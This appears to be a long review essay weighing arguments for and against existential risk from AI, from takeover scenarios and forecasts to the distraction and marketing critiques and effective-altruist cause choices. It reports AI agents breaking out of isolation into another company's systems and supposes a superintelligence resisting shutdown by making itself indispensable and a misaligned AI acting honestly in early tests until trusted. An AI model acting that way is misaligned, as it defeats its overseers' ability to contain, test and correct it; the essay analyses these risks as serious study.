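Swoboda and colleagues answer the essay by separating the choices people have before a superintelligence exists from those they have afterwards. Once it exists, they expect it to get past most obstacles. It could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and keep copies of itself in many places. It would also expect attempts to switch it off, and could make itself so important to power grids and banks that a shutdown would cause chaos.

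People have a better chance of stopping a dangerous system before they build it. Pinker's advice for dealing with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". But to follow that advice, developers have to recognise a dangerous system before they finish it, and all their competitors have to hold back too. Swoboda and colleagues point out that new abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, and that developers understand little of what happens inside them. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023.

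Their case about the later choices relies heavily on defining a superintelligence as better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking. By that definition, it will defeat any safeguard that depends on outwitting it. But a real system could be excellent at finding software flaws and still need people to repair a turbine. A chip factory takes years to build, however intelligent its owner is. These limits make it harder for a newly dangerous AI to take over suddenly.

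These checkpoints give much less protection against an AI that people keep supplying because it is useful. Richards and colleagues observed that "data centers do not build themselves", but technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them without any collective decision about the risk.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as the product of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. In most extinction stories, the direct hazard is an engineered virus or a nuclear weapon, and AI only makes it cheaper or more likely. If a supervirus is possible, people may still invent one without AI, just later. Benthall concludes that anyone serious about extinction risk should be urgently concerned with public health institutions and with laws that discourage work on such viruses.

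That is a good argument for paying for those defences, which would also protect people from a rogue AI, but a weaker one for worrying less about AI. A delay gives defenders time to prepare, and easier access to expertise means more people could attempt an attack. An AI trying to cause harm could also change its plans when doctors responded, which a virus cannot do.

### AI as a normal technology

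Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI will matter a great deal but expect its effects to arrive slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and then people and institutions learn to use them. That last stage can take decades. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electric motors, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Where mistakes can kill, as in medicine, caution and regulation slow adoption further.

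This is partly why Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that people can control AI. Before an organisation trusts a system with important decisions, the system has to perform reliably on less important ones, and a system that took instructions absurdly literally would fail early. They also expect familiar engineering methods to help, such as restricting what a system can reach, monitoring it and building in fail-safes. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than try to stop powerful AI from spreading, because they think such attempts would concentrate power in a few companies or governments.

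Some recent evidence supports them. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of the tasks. Models with very high benchmark scores can still be poor replacements for a competent colleague, which gives employers a reason to adopt them slowly.

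However, an AI could escape control without first spreading through the economy. The companies that build the most advanced models are also among the first to use them, for writing code and running experiments, so a dangerous system might do its damage from inside the company that built it. Extending trust gradually also works only if an AI's behaviour on low-stakes tasks predicts its behaviour on high-stakes ones. An employee who plans to steal from a bank may act honestly until given access to the vault, and a misaligned AI capable of similar planning would also pass the early tests.

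OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when they were supposed to be isolated, so ordinary containment has already failed once at a leading company. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that nobody died, investigators worked out what had happened, and engineers can learn from the failure, as they did with aircraft. But that answer holds only as long as accidents stay small enough to learn from.

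### Runaway self-improvement

Much of the fear of a sudden loss of control comes from I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machine intelligence grows at an accelerating rate. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that supporters of this idea have given little evidence for such growth, and he gives several reasons to doubt it. One is that good ideas become harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years for decades, but maintaining that pace came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Another is that speeding up one part of a process leaves the slower parts as bottlenecks. Chips also face physical limits, and huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in ability.

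A simple version of the models that economists use for research shows what the disagreement turns on. Let *A* be the level of AI capability and *R* the amount of research effort. Suppose that capability grows at the rate

*g* = *cR*^λ / *A*^β

Here *c* is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If AI systems do the research, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if β is larger. If λ is 0.6, for example, a tenfold gain in capability doubles the growth rate when β is 0.3 and halves it when β is 0.9. Most of Thorstad's arguments are reasons to expect a high β, or to expect that research effort won't keep pace with capability because experiments also need chips and time.

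Nobody knows the true values, but part of the feedback loop now exists. With access to internal data, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

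This finding weakens Thorstad's argument but does not refute it. Progress may have doubled in speed because researchers handed routine coding over to AI, a gain they can make only once. Well-specified tasks are also the easiest for developers to train AI to do. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

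If Thorstad is right, people will have more time to notice and correct mistakes. That would rule out the most sudden scenarios, but Carlsmith's argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Even if AI systems took twenty years to overtake humans, they could still end up with power that nobody could take back.

### "It is too far off"

About a fifth of the people who disagreed with the extinction statement told Rethink Priorities that AI was not a threat yet. One said they couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. Another thought that any danger was years, decades or even a century away. Many concluded that nobody needed to worry about AI because it could not cause extinction in 2023. That follows only if AI will not soon become capable of causing extinction, or if people could solve the problem quickly once it did.

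Forecasts have moved much earlier since then. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, released on 10 November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. The update puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026).

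These forecasts could easily be too early. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so its update and METR's assessment probably draw on much of the same evidence. People who join a group that studies the arrival of superhuman AI are also likely to have expected it early before they joined. Epoch AI's test suggests that current models still lack some of the skills of good researchers, since they relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Still, someone who calls the danger too distant to think about now has to explain why a group of forecasters is wrong by decades, when recent forecasts that missed have mostly been too late.

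Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects Jacob Coxon's warning that the human species might be gone within five years. Marcus could be right about that even if superhuman AI arrives in 2028, because predicting what AI will be able to do is different from predicting that it will kill people. Early arrival bears mainly on the first step of Carlsmith's argument. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that such powerful AI will be built this century and a 4% chance that it would then end in catastrophe, for a total risk of 2%. Becoming certain that the AI is coming would raise the total only to 4%.

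Timing affects the later steps somewhat, as the Forecasting Research Institute's experts recognised, because faster progress leaves less time for alignment research and new laws. But a late arrival would not justify waiting. If superintelligence is twenty-five years away and researchers need twenty years to learn how to control it, they would have to start within five years.

### Failed prophecies and invented numbers

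One of Rethink Priorities' respondents remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed. People have predicted the end of the world for centuries, and forecasters of lesser disasters have often been wrong too. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but famines on that scale never came.

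The failure of every past prediction of human extinction is weak evidence of safety, though, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. People in any surviving world would see the same record, whether their world was safe or merely lucky. Smaller disasters leave survivors, so failed predictions of them, such as Ehrlich's, are a good reason not to treat an expert's alarm as proof. But they don't help us judge whether a particular danger is real. Critics found the flaws in Ehrlich's forecast by looking at farming and birth rates, and the forecast about AI needs the same kind of examination.

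Doubters also complain that the probabilities are made up. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, a podcast interview with Pinker, Shermer (2026) asks where the "precise-sounding estimates" come from, and Robbins quotes Pinker calling them "moods with decimal points". Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a skeptical talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, recounts how physicists asked, before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, whether the explosion could make the nitrogen in the air fuse and set the atmosphere on fire. They could calculate a margin of safety because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, but nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligent machine would behave.

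This is a strong objection to false precision. Nobody can tell a one-in-five chance of extinction from a one-in-three chance, and a plan that makes sense at only one of those figures is a bad one. But the lack of a theory does not make the true probability low. If the physicists of 1945 had been unable to do the calculation, they would have had less reason to go ahead with the test. People also have to act without good numbers, and a government that does nothing about the risk is acting as if the probability were close to zero.

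Richards and colleagues compare concern about AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God, however unlikely God's existence, because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. They are right that an infinite loss would outweigh everything else at any probability above zero, but the case for more spending doesn't depend on an infinite loss. Shulman and Thornley put a finite value on each life and still found that more spending was justified. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is also far above the tiny probabilities that make Pascal's reasoning look absurd. The comparison is a sound objection only to people who would accept any sacrifice to avoid the slightest chance of extinction.

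Richards and colleagues also infer that most AI researchers must think extinction very unlikely, because they still do AI research and do not want strict controls on it. But many of the researchers who saw a substantial chance of extinction in AI Impacts' survey from the same year were still publishing in the field. Someone can believe a technology is dangerous and still work on it for the salary, out of interest, or because they think others will build it anyway.

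### How much each objection is worth

Doubts about what AI systems will want are the strongest reason to lower the probability of an existential catastrophe. If training mostly produces systems with modest, short-term goals and a reliable habit of following instructions, very few of them will have a reason to seek power over people. Ordinary safety engineering and AI's dependence on human labour also lower the probability, mainly by making a sudden takeover difficult. But none of these brings it close to zero, because all of them could fail against an AI that has ambitious goals and behaves well while people give it more and more responsibility.

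Slow adoption and limits on self-improvement mostly postpone the danger. They reduce it only if people use the extra years to learn how to control more capable systems, or to agree on when to stop building them.

The claim that AI cannot get much better than it is now has held up worst. Skeptics made it about models that could not count trophies, and each new generation of models has proved it wrong. The view that superhuman AI is too distant to matter has also become much harder to defend since 2023, and the Hugging Face break-in undermined the belief that AI does only what people tell it to do. A doubter can accept all of this and still reasonably put the risk at 1%, because nobody has yet seen an AI system seek lasting power over people outside a test.

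## Do extinction warnings distract from present harms or serve AI companies?

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. Their editorial combined two objections, as critics still often do. One is that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming, and the other is that it benefits the companies that build AI. Either could be true without the other, and both could be true even if the danger is real.

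### The distraction argument

Attention, money and political effort are limited, and talk of extinction uses some of each. According to the distraction argument, if people talked about extinction less, they would do more about present harms such as biased software, fraud and job loss, and their effort would achieve more.

Attention is limited, but the distraction argument also depends on present harms receiving the attention taken from extinction. A newspaper that drops a story about rogue AI may run one about football instead. The argument also depends on present harms mattering more. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply to the *Nature* editorial, challenges that assumption by arguing that a very large loss can deserve attention even when it is unlikely. If so, moving some attention towards extinction could be an improvement.

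Jecker, Atuire and colleagues give an academic version of the argument in *AI and the falling sky* (2024). They compare the spread of fear about AI to a Buddhist story in which a hare feels a fruit fall on its head, decides that the earth is ending and starts a stampede. They think extinction makes headlines and people then give it more weight than the evidence supports. A BMJ blog post about the paper, *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), lists some of the problems they want people to look at instead, including racial and gender discrimination, child sexual abuse and the exploitation of workers. Jecker and colleagues also object that the technology leaders who raise the alarm have a financial interest in AI, and that the industry is too narrow a group to speak for humanity.

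Jecker and colleagues recommend taking extinction seriously alongside other dangers, an approach they call a "wide-angle lens." Someone who wants more spent on both could therefore agree with them.

The argument returned in a more political form after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for the November issue of *Prospect*, Ball complains that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best. Ball thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that critics should attack this framing instead of arguing about probabilities. The industry's influence may explain why the warnings spread so easily, but whether they are true does depend on the probabilities.

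Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, argues that reporters who wrote about AI killing everyone seldom mentioned corruption or deregulation, and that their coverage hid a deadlier problem, the collapse of the American agencies that should protect the public. Yet Bode accepts that criminals could use AI to develop biological weapons or take down an energy grid. AI-assisted biological weapons are among the main routes to an existential catastrophe. Agencies able to enforce safety rules would help against both that danger and the present harms that concern Bode.

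### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument most directly, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential threats from AI. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

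The table shows how the ratings of people who read the extinction headlines differed from the control group's.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |
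| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so they adjusted for the likelihood that some results would look significant by luck. After the adjustment, only the two increases in the first row and the February increase in the second were statistically significant. Extinction headlines therefore made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. In February, the headlines also raised concern about immediate harms, whereas the distraction argument predicts that they would lower it. Overall, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

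The only sign of distraction appeared in May, when people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to have less impact. That result narrowly missed significance after the adjustment, and it did not recur in the larger June sample. The unweighted average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so any distraction of this kind is probably small.

But participants could raise one score without lowering another, while an editor has to choose which stories fit on the front page. The experiment also measured the effect of five headlines within one survey, while the critics are worried about years of coverage. By 2024 even the control group had lived through many months of warnings. Hoes was cautious about the finding, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present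 problems.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts the experiment as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals. It leaves open whether extinction warnings affect institutions' agendas, which experts they consult, and what funders and regulators focus on, none of which a survey of the public can measure.

Polling from autumn 2026 is consistent with the experiment's findings. In early October, after a month of alarming news, about eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Associated Press reported that they were about as likely to want the government to protect workers. Few people seem to have dropped one concern for the other, though worry about jobs might have been higher without the extinction headlines.

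### What politicians, donors and editors did

Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs of distraction in law and funding. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but anyone can check the government actions they cite. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the Center for AI Safety's statement, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses.

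The clearest evidence on the other side is Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers argued that existing national and international processes were better suited to addressing present harms. Swoboda and colleagues compare this focus to that of climate summits, which concentrate on global warming because countries can tackle local air pollution on their own.

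Funding for work on present harms also continued after the warnings of spring 2023. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. That was almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Google searches for AI ethics held steady or grew. In a simple statistical model, greater interest in extinction was associated with slightly less interest in copyright, but had no clear effect on most other topics.

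The warnings may still have drawn some attention or money away from present harms. ChatGPT made people more interested in almost everything about AI, so concern about present harms could have grown even faster without talk of extinction. Most of the evidence also dates from 2023 and 2024, before philanthropic spending on AI safety passed $1 billion a year. A better test would be to track what, if anything, particular funders and legislative committees cut when they took up existential risk.

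There is little newer evidence on press coverage. CARMA, a media-monitoring company, found that cybercrime, misinformation, legal disputes, disruption to jobs and military uses drove negative coverage of AI in the first half of 2026. Extinction was evidently not crowding out those subjects then. But Bode complains about the September warnings, which came after that period.

Still, there are some trade-offs. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that removing biased material from training data might do little to prevent extinction, so a regulator with a small staff may have to choose between addressing present harms and reducing extinction risk. Other measures help with both. For example, if companies had to pay for the damage their AI caused, they would have more reason to prevent discrimination as well as break-ins by rogue agents.

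### Warnings as a sales pitch

The marketing argument is that companies gain when people think AI could end the world, because the product then seems extraordinarily powerful. This could be true even if the warnings didn't distract anyone from present harms. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes both the marketing and distraction arguments. Marx (2026) also makes both in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, and considers the companies' damage to the environment a greater threat than rogue AI.

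In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that extinction warnings help AI companies attract investment, whether or not the speakers intend it. Companies that need vast amounts of capital have to convince investors that they are building the most powerful technology in history. A machine that could destroy civilisation also sounds capable of routine office work, such as handling email.

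The warnings in September 2026 AIroused suspicion because Anthropic was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked analysts how the warnings would affect the IPO. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that such publicity was "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow". Singh also said that if powerful AI threatens companies and governments, they will have to buy AI to defend themselves, which makes previously optional spending necessary.

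Other financiers were less sure that the warnings were good for business. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that some feared the warnings could prompt the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute everyone else's shares. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said that the end of civilisation did not particularly come up in meetings with investors.

Serazio's own research suggests that companies do not rely on doom to win customers. Serazio examined more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. The advertisers offered help with book clubs and children's fan letters. If fear of extinction sells AI, it must sell it mainly to investors and governments.

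Critics also suspect that stories about rogue machines shift blame away from the people who built them. The British public still mostly holds companies responsible. After reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, YouGov asked who bore the most responsibility for such incidents. Of those polled, 56% chose the company that built and deployed the system, while 14% chose individual researchers or engineers. Almost two-thirds wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI causes.

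### Who gives the warnings, and at what cost

The fear that machines could take control is older than AI companies. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace it to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that machines might one day rule the world, and to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that we should expect them to take control. Neither had an AI product to sell, though a company today could still repeat their warning because it is good for business.

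In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents in industry and academia gave the same median answers to the questions about extinction. If commercial motives explained the concern, those in industry should have been more worried. Technology companies also send different messages about the risk. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and dismissed many predictions as speculative. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, co-wrote a piece in *Noema* arguing that talk of extinction could distract from AI's present dangers. Playing down the danger can also serve a company, because it weakens the case for strict rules.

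Companies in other industries have usually played down the risks of their products, and Swoboda and colleagues give tobacco and energy companies as examples. They also cite a 2024 whistleblower complaint alleging that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. If the allegation is true, OpenAI was trying to keep some warnings quiet while its chief executive gave others in public. This would make sense if the company wanted to control the message, but not if it simply profited from alarm.

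A warning is stronger evidence that the speaker believes it when a nonbeliever would be unlikely to give it. Suppose an executive who believes in the danger has an 80% chance of warning about it, and one who doesn't has a 60% chance, because warnings attract investors. A listener who thought there was a 50% chance that the executive believed in the danger should raise that only to 57% after hearing the warning. Now suppose that 4% of employees who believe in the danger resign in protest, compared with 0.5% of those who don't. If the listener thought there was a 50% chance that an employee believed in the danger, a resignation in protest should raise that to 89%.

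These invented numbers illustrate why Hinton's departure from Google and Coxon's from Anthropic are better evidence of sincerity than an executive's essay. 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese report on a discussion among editors of the technology site TechCrunch, quotes one of them, Anthony Ha, making this point about Coxon. Another, Kirsten Korosec, thought that many of the warnings were sincere but still worked as a display of strength. Bode is less impressed by Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for only four months, and by researchers who speak up after years of good pay. Sincere people can also be wrong, so even a resignation that involves sacrifice is much stronger evidence of what the speaker believes than of what AI will do.

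### Rules that favour large companies

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules for their own benefit. A large AI company might welcome expensive regulation because its smaller competitors could not afford to comply. A $5 million safety test would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of one earning $10 million. If fear of extinction persuaded politicians to require such tests of every AI company, the leading ones could gain despite the expense.

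The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have been of little use to companies that wanted to use extinction warnings to suppress small competitors, because it mainly burdened companies able to build the largest models. Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive, and that the bill might hold back the state's AI companies. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic asked for changes and then gave the amended version qualified support.

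In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that the leading American companies cooperate on slowing down. It is harder to judge whether this plan would serve Anthropic, because that depends on which companies it would bind and who would enforce it. If only the leaders slowed down, their competitors could catch up. If the government then imposed the same pace on everyone, the leaders could keep their advantage for years.

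Critics also accuse executives of using the debate to argue for self-regulation, which is nearly the opposite of inviting strict rules. Swoboda and colleagues agree that this could draw attention away from present harms, but note that companies in many industries prefer to regulate themselves. They add that existential risk strengthens the case for outside regulation. Critics can also use the warnings against the companies, as Current Affairs does in *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*.

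People who profit from a warning have a reason to exaggerate, but they may still be right. Serazio accepts that the risks of AI can be real even if talking about them is good advertising. Given this conflict of interest, it is fair to give the executives' word little weight and look at the rest of the evidence. That leaves the academics' estimates, the superforecasters' lower ones and the behaviour of AI systems in tests, so the case for concern does not depend on trusting anyone who owns shares in an AI company.

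### Whether the public trusts the speakers

Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies. In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, only 3% had a lot of trust in them, and 45% had none. A summer poll by CNBC and Generation Lab asked young people whether they trusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. According to Euronews (2026), most of the 1,088 respondents distrusted every one of them. TechSpot reports that the respondents were aged 18 to 34, and that the most trusted leaders were Microsoft's Satya Nadella (35%) and OpenAI's Sam Altman (31%).

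Yet about half the respondents to POLITICO's poll thought the leaders meant their extinction warnings, roughly twice the share who saw them as marketing. If the POLITICO and Quinnipiac samples were alike, at least a fifth of Americans distrust the people who run AI companies and still consider their warnings sincere. These views are compatible, just as someone can believe a factory owner who admits that the boiler might explode and still think less of the owner for keeping the factory open.

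## Why do some people who accept the risk work on other causes?

Some people who believe AI could cause human extinction still donate to or work on other causes, such as malaria prevention, farm animal welfare or climate change. The best evidence about their reasons comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them know the arguments about AI well, so unfamiliarity probably explains less of their disagreement than of the public's.

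In the 2024 EA Survey, the most recent survey of the movement's priorities, about 1,850 people rated how much priority each cause should get. About 70% rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about 70% did the same for global health and poverty, so at least 40% or so must have rated both that highly. AI risks were a "top priority" for 35%, global health for 30%, animal welfare for 21% and biosecurity (mainly preventing pandemics) for 15%. At least half thought every cause on the list deserved significant resources, according to *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2026), a summary by Rethink Priorities.

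Global health was clearly the top cause in 2015. AI risks and animal welfare are the only causes that have risen steadily since the survey first included them. People who are more involved in the movement favour work on AI risk more. Highly engaged respondents would give 39% of the movement's resources to long-term causes, which include AI risk, and 30% to people's present needs. Less engaged respondents would give 30% to long-term causes and 46% to present needs. Involvement may persuade people to favour work on AI risk, or those who dislike the movement's turn towards AI may drift away.

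### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists usually compare causes by asking how important a problem is, how tractable it is (how much of it extra effort would solve) and how neglected it is. Coefficient Giving created this framework, and 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, helped to put it into numbers. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines each factor so that multiplying them gives the good done by an extra dollar:

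- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

When we multiply the three factors, the percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. The same method works for an extra year of someone's labour.

A larger problem can rank lower in this comparison. Suppose people already spend $100 million a year on each of two problems, and a donor has another $1 million to give.

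| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving all of it | 1 billion years of healthy life | 50 million years |
| Importance: good done per 1% solved | 10 million years | 500,000 years |
| Tractability: share solved by a 1% increase in resources | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Neglectedness: increase in resources from $1 million | 1% | 1% |
| Good done by the donor's $1 million | 1,000 years | 5,000 years |

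Suppose problem A is 20 times as large as problem B, but the same money would solve 100 times as large a share of problem B. The money would then do five times as much good on problem B. 80,000 Hours gives ageing as a real example of a huge problem that may be a poor choice. Ageing causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health and few institutes study how to prevent it, but many scientists think it is very hard to solve.

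The ranking depends heavily on the tractability figure. If a 1% increase in resources solved 0.001% of problem A instead of 0.0001%, the donor would do 10,000 years' worth of good by giving to A, and should choose it. So people who agree about the danger from AI can still disagree about where to give.

Neglectedness matters because funders tend to pay for the best projects first. 80,000 Hours thinks that each doubling of a field's resources typically achieves about as much as the last. On that assumption, if philanthropic giving to AI safety triples in 2026, as expected, the next dollar would achieve about a third as much. People who chose AI safety years ago because few others worked on it would now have a weaker reason to stay.

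The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that effective altruists give too much weight to how neglected a problem is. A problem may attract little money because nobody knows how to solve it, and 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when others have bad reasons for neglecting the problem. A crowded field can also have excellent projects left to fund, as global health does.

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* describes how the organisation began with global poverty, where proven ways to help exist. It then looked at factory farming, which affects around a trillion animals a year and gets about a thousandth of the funding that global health does, and later at future generations. A copy of its list of problems published by Small Wars Journal (2026) ranks power-seeking AI first, engineered pandemics third, factory farming sixth, global health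 eighth and climate change ninth.

80,000 Hours decided in April 2025 to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it acknowledges that others may disagree because they expect AGI later, think it less risky, or see more value in helping people into many different causes.

### Reasons for choosing something else

For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (2022), Lukas Trötzmüller interviewed 22 effective altruists who doubted that general AI could plausibly cause extinction or who thought that the movement overrated AI safety. Many accepted that extinction was plausible. Trötzmüller recruited them mainly through online groups and did not count how often each argument came up, so the interviews don't show how common each reason is. They also predate ChatGPT's release.

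Several interviewees wanted evidence that work on AI achieves something. A health charity can hand out mosquito nets in some villages and compare deaths there with deaths elsewhere, but nobody can compare a world that funded AI safety with one that didn't. One interviewee had learned from working in international development that "nice-sounding ideas" without evidence tend to fail and often make things worse. Another could read detailed reports from the charity evaluator GiveWell, but had found mostly analogies and short stories about AI.

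This is a good reason to expect less from an untested project, and 80,000 Hours also assumes a project is not very effective until evidence suggests otherwise. But a donor who funds only what trials can measure will never fund protection against a disaster that has not happened. Choosing measurable work makes most sense for someone who thinks the untested projects are mostly useless, not just uncertain.

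Other interviewees doubted that anyone could do much about the risk. One thought small research institutes could not contribute because only large AI companies had the most advanced models. That is a reason to fund different work on AI, such as influencing the companies or their regulators, as the interviewee recommended. Another expected a rogue researcher to build dangerous AI regardless of the rules. That would be a reason to give up on the problem, but the most advanced models need data centres that no lone researcher could afford, at least until computing becomes much cheaper.

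Some people who accepted the risk were content to leave the problem to the talented people already working on it. But by one estimate, the whole field had about 400 full-time workers at the time, which may have been too few, however talented they were.

The fear that safety work speeds up AI development is more serious, because it means that tractability could be negative. Suppose that a research programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 0.02 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount by helping companies build stronger models sooner. On average it lowers the risk by 0.004 points, a fifth of what its supporters hope for. If the odds were reversed, it would raise the risk on average. Health charities can also do harm, but they can usually detect it and stop.

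A stranger argument holds that safety measures are dangerous even if they work for a while. If AI is bound to fail badly at some point, and more capable systems do more damage, then postponing the first failure makes it worse. The argument fails unless it is true both that nobody can prevent the failure altogether and that people would not use the extra time well.

People also differ in what they are good at. According to 80,000 Hours, the best performers in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the typical one, and someone who finds the work completely demotivating will achieve almost nothing. So even if AI safety were ten times as pressing as tuberculosis, a brilliant tuberculosis researcher who would be a mediocre AI researcher might do more good by staying in tuberculosis research. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees worried that the movement made such people feel guilty for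 not working on AI, even though the field had few jobs for them. This applies much less to donors, since a dollar from a tuberculosis researcher buys as much AI safety work as a dollar from anyone else.

Some interviewees prioritized people who are suffering now. One, who had joined the movement because of global poverty, objected to prizes for imagining future worlds with AI, thinking of how many children the money could save. Another feared that concern about AI would become a way for rich countries to put their own interests ahead of present suffering. Many people feel a stronger duty to a child who is certainly dying than to a larger number who might die, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

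That duty does not always favour global health, because AI could also kill people alive now if it caused extinction soon. If superhuman AI is a few years away, the choice is mainly between preventing certain deaths and possible ones, rather than between helping present and future people. One interviewee preferred to fund work on preventing nuclear war and bioweapons because general AI seemed more than 50 years away, but would "definitely" have wanted a lot of effort on AI if it were due in 20. Forecasts have since shortened to well under 20 years.

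Each alternative cause also has its own appeal. People who think animal suffering matters nearly as much as human suffering can see factory farming as a catastrophe already under way, larger than any human problem. In the 2024 survey, respondents who thought it more than 10% likely that ants can have good or bad experiences, such as pain, gave animal welfare a higher priority.

Some people who worry about extinction work on pandemics because they want a better-understood problem. Defences against engineered diseases also help against natural ones, so the spending is useful even if nobody ever releases an extinction-level virus.

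The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in a thousand from climate change and one in ten from misaligned AI. People who choose to work on climate change usually have reasons other than extinction risk, including the damage it already does and how clear its causes are. One interviewee pointed out that scientists understand the atmosphere well enough to say what would help, and could not find anything comparable for AI.

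### How much is the future worth?

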